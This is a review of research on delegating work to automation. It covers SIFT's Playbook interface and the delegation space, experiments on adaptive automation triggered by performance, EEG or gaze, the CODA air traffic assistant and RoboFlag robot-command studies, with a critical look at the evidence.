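| A goal | Put this airfield out of action | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot |
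| A full or partial plan | Fly an airfield denial mission | Carry out the plan if possible, or report that it cannot |
| A required action or state | Go by way of this staging point | Include it, or report that it cannot |
| A resource | Use these two aircraft | Plan with them, or report that it cannot |
| A forbidden action or state | Do not fly through this valley | Avoid it, or report that it cannot |
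| A policy | Requests for weather data have an importance of 0.2 | Get the most value under the policy |

Goals and plans look similar, but a subordinate who receives a plan must follow it regardless of the outcome. If the plan is to fly an airfield denial mission, the aircraft must go even if the enemy has already abandoned the airfield. If the goal is to put the airfield out of action, the automation may not need to send an aircraft. A goal gives the automation more freedom to find a better method, but also more opportunity to surprise the operator.

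No single prototype supported all of these instructions. Early versions of Playbook let operators give plans and requirements. Supporting goals would have meant changing the task model, which contained actions and only implied the goals behind them. The 2002 paper required that operators be able to prohibit tasks or resources, but in 2005 Miller still described prohibitions as something the architecture could support after a modest change.

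SIFT tried out policies in a separate system for sharing battlefield communications capacity. A policy is useful when commanders must give instructions before they know the circumstances. The commander assigns values to outcomes instead of ordering an action. One rule might give any request for weather data an importance of 0.2, while another gives 0.8 to weather data that a reconnaissance task requests from a particular satellite for a particular division. The software checks the rules in order, usually from the most specific to the most general, and the first match sets the value. A resource manager then uses the values to decide which requests get capacity first.

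Several commanders' policies may apply to the same request. In Miller's example, the immediate commander's policy gives a request a value of 0.9. The next commander up gives it 0.5 and has chosen to overrule subordinates, so the value becomes 0.5. The top commander gives it 0.7 and has chosen to average the two, so the final value is 0.6. None of the three chose 0.6, and none could have worked it out without knowing the others' rules. Policies require little attention during a mission, but they make the automation's behavior harder to foresee than named plays do.

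### The delegation space

These instructions describe what a supervisor can tell a subordinate, but not how much the supervisor has delegated. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller proposed three dimensions for measuring this, which together form a "delegation space".

Abstraction is how high-level the delegated task is. An assistant who can act on "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" has more autonomy than one who must be told which website to use and whether to book a car. Aggregation is how many resources the subordinate controls, for example whether the assistant can spend $5,000 of the company's money or only $100. In a military setting, the resources might be a group of drones, one drone or a single sensor on a drone. Authority is how far the subordinate can act without checking with the supervisor. It has seven grades, which the table applies to a drone's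 flight to a target.

| Grade | What the automation may do about the flight |
|---|---|
| Full | Plan the route and fly it, with no duty to report |
| Inform | Plan the route and fly it, but report what it did |
| Override | Plan the route and fly it unless the operator steps in |
| Approval | Plan the route, then wait for consent before flying it |
| Recommend | Suggest a route; the operator decides on one, and who or what flies it |
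| Monitor | Watch while the operator plans and flies, and offer criticism |
| None | Nothing, since the operator has not delegated the flight |

Override closely resembles level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, and Approval closely resembles level 5. At the Approval grade, the automation carries out the plan once the operator agrees, while at Recommend the operator may still do the work by hand.

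The supervisor grants authority over tasks and over resources separately, so describing a delegation takes four pieces of information: the task, the authority over the task, the resources and the authority over the resources. In Miller's example, a subordinate can use its own company's drone without asking but needs approval to use the battalion's. If the company's drone is unavailable, a play that usually runs without questions could produce a request for approval.

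This makes "level of automation" more precise. Sheridan and Verplank's scale mostly describes authority, and the four-stage model adds a rough description of the task. Neither specifies how many vehicles the machine controls. Two systems can both wait for approval before acting, even if one controls a single camera and the other a fleet.

However, the delegation space was a proposed extension of Playbook. Miller acknowledged that Playbook had so far varied only abstraction. Its planner could generally use any equipment available to it and make any plan that satisfied the operator's instructions. It then submitted the plan for approval before or during execution. An operator who sees the plan only after the aircraft has started moving has, in effect, a right to override.

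### Overflying a target in three ways

The drone example from the previous section is a play called "Overfly target", which Miller used to illustrate the delegation space. Its four main steps are getting a drone airborne, flying to the target, photographing it, and a closing stage he calls "destage".

An operator who wants to delegate as much as possible calls the whole play and names the target. The planner then selects a drone, either on the ground or already in the air, and works out the route and how to take the pictures. It could surprise the operator by selecting a drone they were counting on for something else, though they could have prevented this by specifying which drone to use.

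The operator can instead work one step down and delegate only "Fly to target". This assumes that a drone is already airborne, launched either by the operator or by the planner on an earlier command. The planner plans a route and the drone flies it, while the operator keeps control of the photography, so only the route can surprise the operator.

At the lowest level in the example, the operator gives the waypoints one by one, each as a separate command. The automation still flies the drone between them, but the operator chooses the whole route. For a route with eight waypoints, the operator would give one command to delegate the whole play, four to delegate its four main steps separately, or 11 to replace the flight step with individual waypoints. The operator could also require one or two waypoints, say to keep the drone clear of a village, and leave the rest to the planner.

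All these options change the level of abstraction, but the operator could also call the whole play and vary the authority within it. With the mix of grades from the previous section, plus Inform authority over the closing stage, the operator first gets a question about which drone to launch. The operator then hears nothing while the drone flies, receives a suggestion about how to take the photograph, and gets a report after the last stage.

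The operator must therefore attend to the mission at two points, the launch and the photograph. The mission stops at each until the operator responds, so the arrangement could work badly if both fall in a busy period. An operator who expects to be busy might do better to grant the planner more authority over the launch and accept whichever drone it chooses.

Some combinations of task and authority level are impossible or prohibited. If the system does not let a person inspect individual flight-control commands, the automation must have Full or Inform authority over them. If the rules of engagement require human consent for any weapons release, no task that includes one can be set above Approval. Miller suggests making such limits defaults, so the operator does not have to set them each time.

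### Early applications

By 2005, SIFT and its partners had built prototypes for teams of combat drones, small ground robots and mixed groups of uncrewed vehicles. They had also built one for RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag that researchers used to test delegation with human participants.

One project sought to use Playbook to control drones flying among buildings. *A Playbook Approach to Variable Autonomy Control of OAV Groups*, an entry in Inknowvation's directory of US research awards to small businesses, lists DARPA awards to Geneva Aerospace of Texas of $98,513 in 2002 and $1,393,712 in 2003. The second award was for P-VACS, the Playbook-enhanced Variable Autonomy Control System. Playbook was to be the front end, taking the operator's instructions, making plans and replanning when something went wrong. Geneva's existing control system would manage the aircraft at different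 levels of autonomy.

The intended user of P-VACS was a soldier or other operator with minimal training, who would control several aircraft while doing another job and facing interruptions and threats. The company expected its first customer to be the small-drone part of the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme. The award entry describes what the company planned to build and sell, so it is evidence of a funder's interest but not of how well P-VACS worked. Funk, Goldman and colleagues (2004), in *A Playbook Approach to Variable Autonomy Control*, applied the same approach to groups of different types of uncrewed aircraft.

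Perceptronics Solutions proposed a related design that gives the machine more initiative. *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007) describes an interface for one person controlling several ground and air robots. As in Playbook, the operator picks a mission template, such as reconnaissance or finding and destroying roadside bombs, and fills in as much detail as they like. The operator can watch an overview of the robots or examine one robot's faults in detail. They can also search the sensor data by hand or have the software list possible targets.

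The main addition is a software assistant called the Courteous Intelligent Robotic Agent. It suggests the next course of action, draws attention to critical problems and shows what stage the mission has reached. The operator can switch it off. In this report's terms, the design is hybrid because the system can start a change by suggesting one.

Besides making suggestions, the design has another component that selects the display and the mode of automation, based partly on a running assessment of how well the human and robots are performing. Freedy and colleagues write that automation could switch on or off in response to mission events or the operator's performance, but they warn that if a system adapts without the user's approval or knowledge, its unpredictability may outweigh the benefits. The paper does not explain what happens when the operator has chosen one mode and the performance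 assessment favours another, a question any hybrid design has to answer.

At the time of the paper, Perceptronics had designed the interface and developed one team behaviour, searching for roadside bombs. In the planned simulation, one person would use two ground robots and a surveillance helicopter to clear a route for a convoy, while dealing with a blocked road, a lost communications link and a mechanical failure. Freedy and colleagues planned to test whether the design increased workload or slowed switching between tasks. They noted that designers had often released interfaces that seemed beneficial without testing them enough, and that problems had appeared later.

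### What the prototypes establish

The working Airfield Denial prototype showed that a person and a planner could use the same task model, and that the planner could complete a partial plan made from very few selections. It had not been obvious that a hierarchy simple enough for an operator to read would also have enough detail for a planner.

The 2002 paper does not show that operators do better with Playbook than without it. It lists better situation awareness, more balanced workload and better overall performance among the benefits of delegation, but cites earlier literature for them. Playbook did not yet have a simulation good enough to test these claims with people. In 2005 Miller still described the work as proof of concept, with different features in different systems. The figure of five selections does not include the time an operator needs to decide on a target or to check whether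 the returned plan is good.

Playbook is also a commercial product, and its developer, SIFT, has an interest in the results. SIFT holds a trademark on the name and has offered Playbook in bids for government contracts, including *Mission Planning for Resources in Integrated Mixed Undersea Systems*, a Navy SBIR proposal for software to plan underwater missions. Miller, who works for SIFT, co-wrote much of the literature on Playbook, including the 2007 paper with Parasuraman and *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Miller, Draper and colleagues, 2013). Parasuraman also co-wrote the Perceptronics paper, so that design is not independent support for delegation.

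One exception is *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018), a NASA report on a study of delegation by plays, which Miller did not co-write. A developer who writes the plays and also helps choose the test tasks can easily end up with plays that suit those tasks unusually well, so tests by other people, or on tasks that the plays were not written for, are more informative. A developer's involvement does not make a result wrong, though, and in the early papers the team is open about what it had not built or tested.

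### Where the design can fail

Someone has to write the plays beforehand. In principle, an operator could create a new mission type in the early prototype, either from existing tasks or from scratch, but SIFT had not implemented this. If no play covers a situation, the operator can still combine lower-level tasks or give waypoints one at a time. This keeps the operator in control but loses most of the time savings, possibly during an emergency. A larger library would cover more situations but give the operator more names to remember and more chances to pick the wrong play.

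A play can also seem to fit a situation and still go wrong because of something nobody mentioned. Miller argued in 2014 that instructions cannot cover everything, because a supervisor who had to foresee every contingency would be writing a computer program. People fill the gaps with common sense. For example, a team captain doesn't need to tell players not to shoot their opponents, even though shooting them might help the play succeed.

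Miller calls this background of unstated rules and priorities a "backplane". Some control systems already have a limited version, with rules that make a drone return to a set point if it loses its control signal, or alert the operator when it has just enough fuel to get home. He wanted such rules to work more closely with the plays, so that the software would warn the pilot before starting a play that would run the fuel down to that limit. He accepted that, in any moderately complex system, combining explicit instructions with background rules will sometimes produce unexpected results. For example, a drone that loses its signal halfway through a search might fly to its return point, and an operator who regains contact a few minutes later might assume it is still searching.

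The planner will also sometimes fail to find a plan, and the operator has to be able to tell why. The reason is easy to see when a target is out of range, but harder when instructions conflict only in combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone has fuel for 100 minutes and the direct trip takes 80. Avoiding a valley adds 12 minutes, and assembling with other drones adds 10. The drone can follow either instruction alone, but following both would take 102 minutes. A useful message would show that these two instructions conflict and that dropping either would solve the problem, rather than only reporting that no plan exists.

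A feasible but poor plan is more dangerous than an infeasible one, because nothing prompts the operator to look at it. The prototype's planner chose among possible completions by how they used resources. The route that uses the fewest resources might take the drone over the same road every day. An experienced commander would avoid this, but the planner would not account for it unless someone had included that concern in the model. The operator can catch such a mistake only by inspecting the plan, which takes up some of the time that calling the play was meant to save.

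## Experiments on automation that changes its own level

With Playbook, the automation helps only after the operator calls a play. Adaptive automation helps without being asked, so its designers must find a signal that shows when the operator needs help, set a threshold for acting on it, and write a rule for handing the work back. Each experiment tests one combination of the three, so a poor result may come from a bad threshold rather than a flaw in the idea of adapting.

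### What can trigger a change

*Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) sorts triggers by where their information comes from. Operator-based triggers include measurements of a person's performance or body, as well as a direct request, which makes the system adaptable. System-based triggers use the state of the machine, such as a car's speed. Environment-based triggers use outside events. For example, an aircraft may start its defences when it detects anti-aircraft radar. Task-based triggers use progress through the work, and spatiotemporal triggers use time or position, such as ten miles before an airliner starts its descent.

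Experimenters tend to use a shorter list of triggers for changing the level of automation. It groups everything outside the operator under "critical events" and divides triggers based on the operator into performance, physiology and models.

| Trigger | What it senses | Where the threshold comes from | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event, time or place | A failure, a threat, a phase of the mission, the clock | The designer's judgement that the moment is usually demanding | Helps people who are coping and misses overload from other causes |
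| Performance | Errors, missed changes, slow responses | Scores from practice or from earlier participants | Acts late, and may not hand the work back |
| Physiology | Brain waves, heart rate, gaze | Recordings of the same person doing easy and hard work | Noise causes false switches, and smoothing out the noise causes delay |
| Operator model | The operator's likely task, load or need for help | A comparison of predicted demand with capacity | Fails when someone works in an unexpected way |
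| Combination | Two or more of the above | A limit for each signal and a rule for combining them | Signals disagree, and the result is hard to foresee |

Models are the least familiar entry. Feigh and colleagues cite a 2005 model by Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey that used physiological measures and a description of the task to predict whether a person could be interrupted. Its predictions matched people's own reports 78 percent of the time, so a system relying on it would have misjudged the moment about one time in five.

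Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, tested a simpler model, which stored the average time an operator needed to complete a mission. Thirty volunteers each supervised six simulated drones that kept entering and leaving target areas. An operator who needs three seconds for a target can't finish in time for a drone with two seconds left, and trying may leave too little time for another drone with four seconds left. The software combined these times with the operator's gaze to show which drone to deal with next, and it changed the colour of displays when time was short. Participants completed 97.3 percent of 170 missions with this display and 95.4 percent with the conventional one, a gain of about three missions. The software changed only what operators saw, not which tasks they did, so the study provides little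 evidence about changing the level of automation.

### Lag, false switches and oscillation

*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) shows how researchers set a physiological threshold. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain waves through electrodes on the scalp, on student air traffic controllers. Before the test, each student handled three minutes each of easy and hard traffic. Software learned which features of that student's signal distinguished easy traffic from hard, and the researchers chose the threshold that best balanced missed hard moments against false alarms. On calibration data held back from training, the software was right 75 percent of the time on average.

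Even a fairly accurate classifier can give mostly false alarms if overload is rare. Suppose it classifies 75 percent of both overloaded and ordinary moments correctly, and an operator is overloaded in 100 moments out of 1,000. It would flag 75 of those 100 moments and 225 of the 900 ordinary ones, so only a quarter of its alarms would be real.

Averaging the signal over time removes many of these errors but delays the response. Aricò and colleagues averaged over 30 seconds, a period they chose with controllers and human factors experts. Suppose an operator's index jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 for 20 seconds and then drops back, and the threshold is 0.48, the average in their study. The 30-second average rises above the threshold 14 seconds after the jump and falls below it 36 seconds after the jump. The help is therefore on for 22 seconds, but only six of them fall within the busy period.

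Oscillation is a separate problem that can occur even when the measurement is perfect. If help lowers the signal that switched it on, the signal may fall below the threshold and switch the help off, after which the signal rises again. For example, if an operator's workload is 60 without help and 45 with it, and the threshold is 50, the help will keep switching on and off for as long as the demand lasts.

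The usual remedy is to set a higher threshold for switching on than for switching off. The gap must be at least as large as the amount by which the help reduces workload. In this example the help removes 15 points, so a system that switches on at 50 should not switch off until the reading falls below 35. Designers can also require a minimum time between changes. Both remedies make the automation steadier, but also slower to return work to an operator who is ready for it.

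Feigh and colleagues point out that earlier researchers concentrated on when to start an adaptation and paid less attention to how long it should last or when it should end. Yet aircraft have crashed after the autopilot disengaged without the crew expecting it.

### What the adaptive version has to beat

Experiments on adaptive automation test different things depending on the comparison. Comparing it with no automation shows whether the help is useful, but any benefit may have nothing to do with the timing of the help. Comparing it with automation that stays on shows whether varying the help is better than giving it all the time. To test whether the trigger matters, experimenters need a group whose automation switches on and off just as often but regardless of the operator's state. In the strictest version, a yoked design, each person in this group has automation that switches on and off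 at the same times as that of a partner in the adaptive group.

Comparing an operator's performance before and after a switch is weaker than any of these, because a performance trigger changes the level of automation when the operator is doing badly, and performance often recovers without help.

None of these comparisons shows whether operators would have chosen the level better than the automation did. Testing that requires a group of operators who can change the level themselves. Only a few studies had such a group, including a 2006 test of a brain-based system by Bailey and colleagues and a 2012 study by Kidwell and colleagues.

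### A scheduled return to manual control

One of the simplest forms of adaptation needs no sensor. *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, describes an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which participants in a flight simulation tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines. Engine monitoring stayed automated throughout for the control group, while the adaptive groups took it over for ten minutes in the middle and then gave it back. Afterwards, the adaptive groups caught significantly more of the automation's errors than the control group.

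This is good evidence against leaving a monitoring task automated all the time. The benefit appeared after the manual period, when both groups were using the same automation again, so it cannot have come from operators doing the task by hand then. The ten minutes of manual control may have refreshed their knowledge of the engine displays or reminded them that the displays needed watching.

However, a timetable could produce the same effect, so the result does not show that a computer needs to sense anything about the operator. The timetable also matters. Feigh and colleagues cite studies that found benefits from switching between manual and automatic control in short or long cycles, and one by Ballas, Heitmeyer and Perez (1992) that found drawbacks. An airline could get some of the benefit without an adaptive system by telling pilots to fly by hand at set times.

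### Performance as the trigger

In 2009 Parasuraman, Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser published results from the drone and robot simulation in which the software switches on target recognition when the operator misses too many changes on the map. Operators noticed more changes and reported less workload with the adaptive recogniser than with one that stayed on. This supports adaptation more strongly than a comparison with manual work would, but it does not show whether the benefit came from the trigger or from varying the automation at all.

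The US Air Force Research Laboratory examined that distinction in a series of studies published from 2011. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises them. Participants supervised several simulated drones, assigning them tasks, rerouting them and analysing the images they sent back. The software scored performance on five types of task and used the scores to raise or lower the level of automation, but only for image analysis.

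In the first of these experiments, participants did better on image analysis and other tasks when the level adapted than when it stayed constant. They also preferred the adaptive version and felt that it reduced their workload. But the software raised the level more often than it lowered it. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to the automation, which tends to improve performance at a high level and so made it harder to meet the criterion for lowering the level again. This would happen, for example, if operators had to improve on a score that was already close to the maximum. The system therefore drifted towards the high fixed level whose drawbacks it was supposed to avoid.

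The researchers then made the criterion for lowering the level easier to meet than the one for raising it. Participants spent more time at lower levels but were still faster and more accurate at image analysis than with a constant level. The number and timing of the changes varied considerably between people and for the same person.

Any change of level might have produced these results, perhaps by keeping people alert. A further experiment therefore divided 24 participants into two groups. In one group the level changed in response to performance, while in the other it changed after set amounts of time, at a frequency taken from an earlier performance-based study. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

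This weakens the case for the trigger but doesn't settle it. If the groups were equal in size, with 12 people in each, the experiment could have reliably detected only a large difference. The performance-based group also had significantly more changes of level than the other group. The researchers recommended a yoked design. Until someone runs one, the gains in the first two experiments are evidence that varying the level helps, but only weak evidence that performance is a good guide to when to change it.

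### Mixed levels across linked tasks

The Air Force simulation also produced some of the most direct evidence on unpredictability, from experiments in which the automation did not adapt. When new imaging tasks arrived, participants allocated them among the drones and then rerouted the drones. Each job had a low level of automation, in which the participant made more of the selections, and a high level, in which the software carried out many of the steps. The experimenters tested all four combinations.

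Participants did both jobs faster when the jobs had similar levels of automation than when one level was high and the other low. The level of one job could therefore slow work on the other. Participants reported fairly low workload, so the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Participants again performed better with similar levels on several tasks.

Ruff and Calhoun interpret this as evidence of mode errors. Their inference is reasonable, but their summary reports performance scores, not how often people were mistaken about the settings. The cause could also be that switching between two styles of work takes time, even for someone who knows which setting applies. Better displays would help with mode errors but might do little to reduce the switching time.

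Either way, the result is awkward for adaptive automation, because a system that raises the level of one task but not the neighbouring one creates this kind of mixture. Ruff and Calhoun warn that raising a level to relieve an overloaded operator, or lowering it to prevent complacency, could do more harm than good overall if it increases confusion. The warning also applies to adaptable automation, because an operator who delegates only some of a set of linked tasks ends up with mixed levels too, although they at least know that they chose them.

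Keeping every task at a high level of automation also has drawbacks. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, participants took longer to complete routing tasks when automation was high, because they spent time checking the advice of an imperfect aid. In a later experiment, some participants missed a routing error that came after a series of correct routes. It is also unclear what "the same level" means for different jobs. Three suggested routes may not demand the same attention as three suggested ways to share out tasks.

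### Brain signals as the trigger

Researchers working with NASA built some of the earliest systems that responded to an operator's brain waves. Alan Pope and colleagues published the basic method in 1995. The software calculated an engagement index from the strength of three frequency bands in the EEG:

engagement = beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Beta waves are typical of alertness, while alpha and theta waves tend to be stronger when people are relaxed or drowsy. Participants worked on a set of simulated flight tasks, one of which was to keep a moving target centred. When the index fell, the software switched this tracking task to manual control, and when the index rose, it automated the task again. This is negative feedback, because each change pushes the operator's index back towards the middle.

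Freeman and colleagues, and later Prinzel and colleagues, used this method to switch the tracking task between manual and automatic. According to Aricò and colleagues, both groups found that workload fell significantly, as measured by the brain index and participants' own ratings. Feigh and colleagues report that Prinzel's version also improved performance, but only on simple tracking tasks.

The NASA researchers also tested the reverse rule, which took work away from disengaged operators and gave more to engaged ones. This is a good control because participants wear the same sensors and use the same software under both rules. But the reverse rule may worsen performance, so a system that outperforms it might not outperform automation fixed at one level.

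In 2007, Glenn Wilson and Chris Russell tested the approach on a more realistic task, a simulated drone mission. They estimated operators' workload from physiological signals and provided help when it was high, and performance improved. A study by Abbass and colleagues used both brain signals and traffic complexity to adapt an air traffic control workstation. Performance improved there too, but the study had only four operators.

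Aricò and colleagues tested 12 student controllers near the end of a three-year course. Each completed two 15-minute scenarios in a realistic simulator, one with the adaptive aids available and one without. Traffic was light for the first five minutes and heavy for the last five. When the index crossed the student's threshold, the screen showed only critical alerts, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, made collision warnings more conspicuous and hid aircraft that would not enter the sector.

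The aids came on significantly more often in heavy traffic than in light traffic, so the trigger was responding to something related to difficulty. The brain index was higher in heavy traffic only without the aids. Reaction times, adjusted for the number of aircraft, were also better with the aids (p = 0.045).

The students rated their workload lower with the aids, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). Aricò and colleagues nevertheless later describe the ratings as confirming the brain data. Each rating covered a whole scenario, including the light traffic, which may have diluted a real effect. The brain index both triggered the aids and served as a measure of their success, so any flaw in it would affect both the triggering and the measurement.

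The larger weakness is that no group had these aids switched on throughout, although a controller might benefit from a less cluttered screen and a highlighted caller at any time. The experiment shows that a brain signal can operate the aids at roughly the right times and that the aids were probably useful, but not that the students did better than they would have with the aids always on.

Part of the difficulty is that workload is hard to measure. In *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, Dehais, Lafont and colleagues (2020) point out that different measures of it can disagree, and that performance can fail in several ways that a single scale does not capture. A bored operator's mind wanders. One who decides the task is impossible may stop trying, and another may persist with a plan that no longer makes sense, like a crew determined to land despite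 bad weather.

Dehais and colleagues propose monitoring for reduced activity in the prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps control attention and action. Because both too little and too much stimulation can reduce this activity, a system that relied on it alone might detect a problem without being able to tell whether to give the operator more work or less. They therefore place the harmful states on two scales, one for engagement with the task and one for arousal.

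### Drivers who look away

A driving experiment shows that the direction of the change matters as much as the trigger. In *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving* (2018), Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter had 31 people steer a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h. Six times during each drive, they had to change a CD when they heard a beep, which meant looking away from the road. An eye tracker detected when they had looked away for 1.5 seconds.

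In the "backup" condition, participants normally steered by hand, and the automation took over when they looked away. In the "forced" condition, the automation normally steered and handed control to participants when they looked away. This resembles a common strategy in partly automated cars, which return control to a driver who is not supervising them. In both conditions, the normal arrangement resumed after participants had looked at the screen for about 4.5 seconds. A third condition had no automated steering.

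| Median result | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| The same, only while steering by hand | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload rating out of 100 | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |

The forced condition was best on average, because the automation was steering 76 percent of the time. But its worst moments were significantly worse than those in the backup condition, because drivers got control back just when they were looking at a CD player. The physical steering wheel also did not follow the automated steering, so the car's steering could jump to a new angle at the handover. The design was meant to make drivers look at the road more, but drivers in the forced condition did not do so more than manual drivers.

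The trigger sometimes switched when nobody had asked the driver to change a CD, possibly because the eye tracker had lost track of the driver's eyes, which the software counted as looking away. It also failed to switch for some drivers who glanced quickly back and forth, because no single glance was long enough. These drivers may have been just as distracted as the others.

Twenty-two of the 31 participants preferred the backup condition. Its advantage depends on conditions that a real car would not meet, because the automated steering never failed and there was no other traffic. Drivers who knew the backup was there also looked away from the road more. Automation that steered all the time would have had almost no lane error, so the experiment does not show that a car should switch at all. The argument for keeping the driver involved is that automation can fail, but the simulation included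 no failures.

### Predicting who will miss a failure

Most triggers are meant to detect present overload. An adaptive system could instead predict whether the operator would cope if the automation failed in the next few minutes. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's reports of their own state could be used to make that prediction.

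In one experiment, 204 students controlled simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation prevented collisions by moving one of the aircraft to a new altitude. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to decide whether the two aircraft would come too close. In both versions, the automation missed six of the 30 conflicts. Every three minutes the simulation paused, and students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10.

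Students with the more automated version took about 12 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. In both versions, students were less likely to catch a conflict the automation had missed if they had recently rated their workload above their own average. Each extra point on the workload rating reduced the odds by a factor of 1.75, so a student who usually catches 80 percent of these conflicts would catch about 70 percent with a rating one point higher. Higher fatigue also predicted that students would catch fewer of these conflicts, while higher trust predicted that they would catch more.

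These relationships are not yet stable enough to build into a system. An earlier study by the same group, with 102 students and the more automated version, found that workload made no difference and that rising trust made people slower to respond. The new study did not reproduce the earlier results for trust or fatigue. Griffiths and colleagues note that the new participants reported more fatigue and workload, which may explain part of the difference. Pausing the work every three minutes for questions would also be impractical in a real control room.

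Even a reliable prediction that a controller is overloaded and likely to miss a failure does not settle how the system should respond. More automation might reduce the load but would make the controller slower to step in, while less would keep the controller more involved with the traffic but add work. The students' state had much the same relationship to their performance in both versions, so it can't be used to choose between them. Postponing minor tasks might be safer than changing the level of automation.

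### Combining signals in the CODA assistant

The COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA), a European project for air traffic control, combines several signals and includes explicit safeguards against oscillation. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) developed its rules and interface in workshops with expert controllers. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* describes this design but reports no performance results.

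CODA may take on only minor tasks, such as a routine change to the code that identifies an aircraft on radar. It may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but not one to keep two aircraft apart. In Manual mode, it only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light mode, which is like level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong mode, which is like level 6, it starts the task and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto it.

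Three indices determine the mode: traffic complexity, the controller's task load, and the controller's mental state as estimated from physiological and behavioural measures. Each takes the value 1, 2 or 3, for low, medium or high, both for the present and for the near future. The software calculates a weighted score for each index:

score = (weight for now × current value) + (weight for soon × predicted value)

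With equal weights, traffic that is medium now and expected to be high scores 0.5×2 + 0.5×3 = 2.5. CODA compares the highest of the three scores with a threshold, and because expected traffic counts toward the score, it can offer help before a peak arrives. It has separate thresholds for moving up and down, and a score must stay past a threshold for a minimum time before the mode changes. The software can record which index caused each change, so a controller or investigator can find out why it happened.

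Because CODA uses the highest score, a single index can raise the level. If traffic is heavy but the controller is coping easily, CODA may still start tasks without asking. The mental-state estimate must be available and reliable before CODA can enter Proactive-Strong mode, but it does not have to indicate strain. The three indices, each with a current and a predicted value, produce 3⁶ = 729 combinations, more than any controller could learn. Veyrié and colleagues therefore propose a short decision tree to reduce them to a few rules that people can inspect.

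If CODA loses a trustworthy estimate of the controller's mental state, its transition rules move it down from Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light, and then to Manual, so that it does not act on bad data about the person. But a loose sensor during a traffic peak could then return routine tasks to the controller at the busiest moment, even though the traffic and task-load scores still indicate a need for help. Elsewhere in the same paper, Veyrié and colleagues would let CODA stay in Proactive-Light without the estimate, depending on the safety policy, which would avoid the worst of this problem.

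## Experiments on delegation by plays

Adaptable automation does not depend on an estimate of the operator's state, so it cannot fail by losing that estimate during a traffic peak, as CODA can. But the operator has to pick a play while busy, and the play has to suit the situation. Researchers have tested plays mostly in simulations where one person commands several robots or aircraft, usually comparing them with setting waypoints for each vehicle by hand.

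### Capture the flag with robots

In the capture-the-flag game RoboFlag, the participant commands one of two equal-sized teams of robots. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with the game, in which participants had up to eight robots and a simple form of Playbook. They could send robots to waypoints or give them ready-made behaviours, such as patrolling the border.

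In one experiment, participants could not predict whether the opposing team would attack or defend. They succeeded in more missions and finished sooner with the delegation interface. Plays probably help when the opponent is unpredictable because participants have to change plans mid-game, and a single command can change what a robot does for some time afterwards.

Another experiment compared waypoints alone, plays alone and a free choice of both. Participants performed best when they could choose freely, but they rated their workload slightly higher. This is a small-scale example of the trade-off that Funk and Miller described, in which deciding how to give a command adds work even when it improves performance.

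The remaining experiment tested eight interfaces. Furukawa, who worked on the study, describes its design in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*. The interfaces varied along two of the dimensions of Miller's delegation space, abstraction (how high-level a command is) and aggregation (how many robots it covers). Of the three kinds of command, a waypoint moved robots to a point, a play made them circle in defence, circle in attack or patrol the border, and a "superplay" committed several robots to an offensive, defensive or mixed strategy.

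| Robots that one command covers | Commands available, one interface for each | Type |
|---|---|---|
| One | Waypoints; plays | Restricted |
| All | Waypoints; superplays | Restricted |
| As many as the participant selects | Waypoints; plays; superplays; any of the three | Flexible |

With four robots, participants did better with the flexible interfaces than with the restricted ones. With eight robots, the advantage disappeared.

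The experiment is weaker evidence about the choice between plays and waypoints than its conclusion might suggest. Three of the four flexible interfaces offered only one kind of command and let participants choose only how many robots received it. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from being able to send some robots forward and keep others back.

Participants rated their workload higher with eight robots than with four, and higher with the interfaces that had only waypoints than with those that had plays. Plays therefore reduced the work of commanding robots. The researchers suspected that full flexibility added some of that work back, which cancelled the benefit of that flexibility when there were eight robots to manage. A participant can pick 15 different groups from four robots and 255 from eight, before deciding what the group should do. Even without considering every group,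 choosing one takes longer when there are more robots.

Furukawa tested this explanation with a computer model of an operator who recognises the situation, makes a decision and carries it out. He simulated 60 seconds of play a thousand times for each combination of interface and number of robots. The simulated workload followed the participants' ratings fairly closely. It was higher with eight robots, generally higher with waypoints, and high when the operator could choose freely among all the commands.

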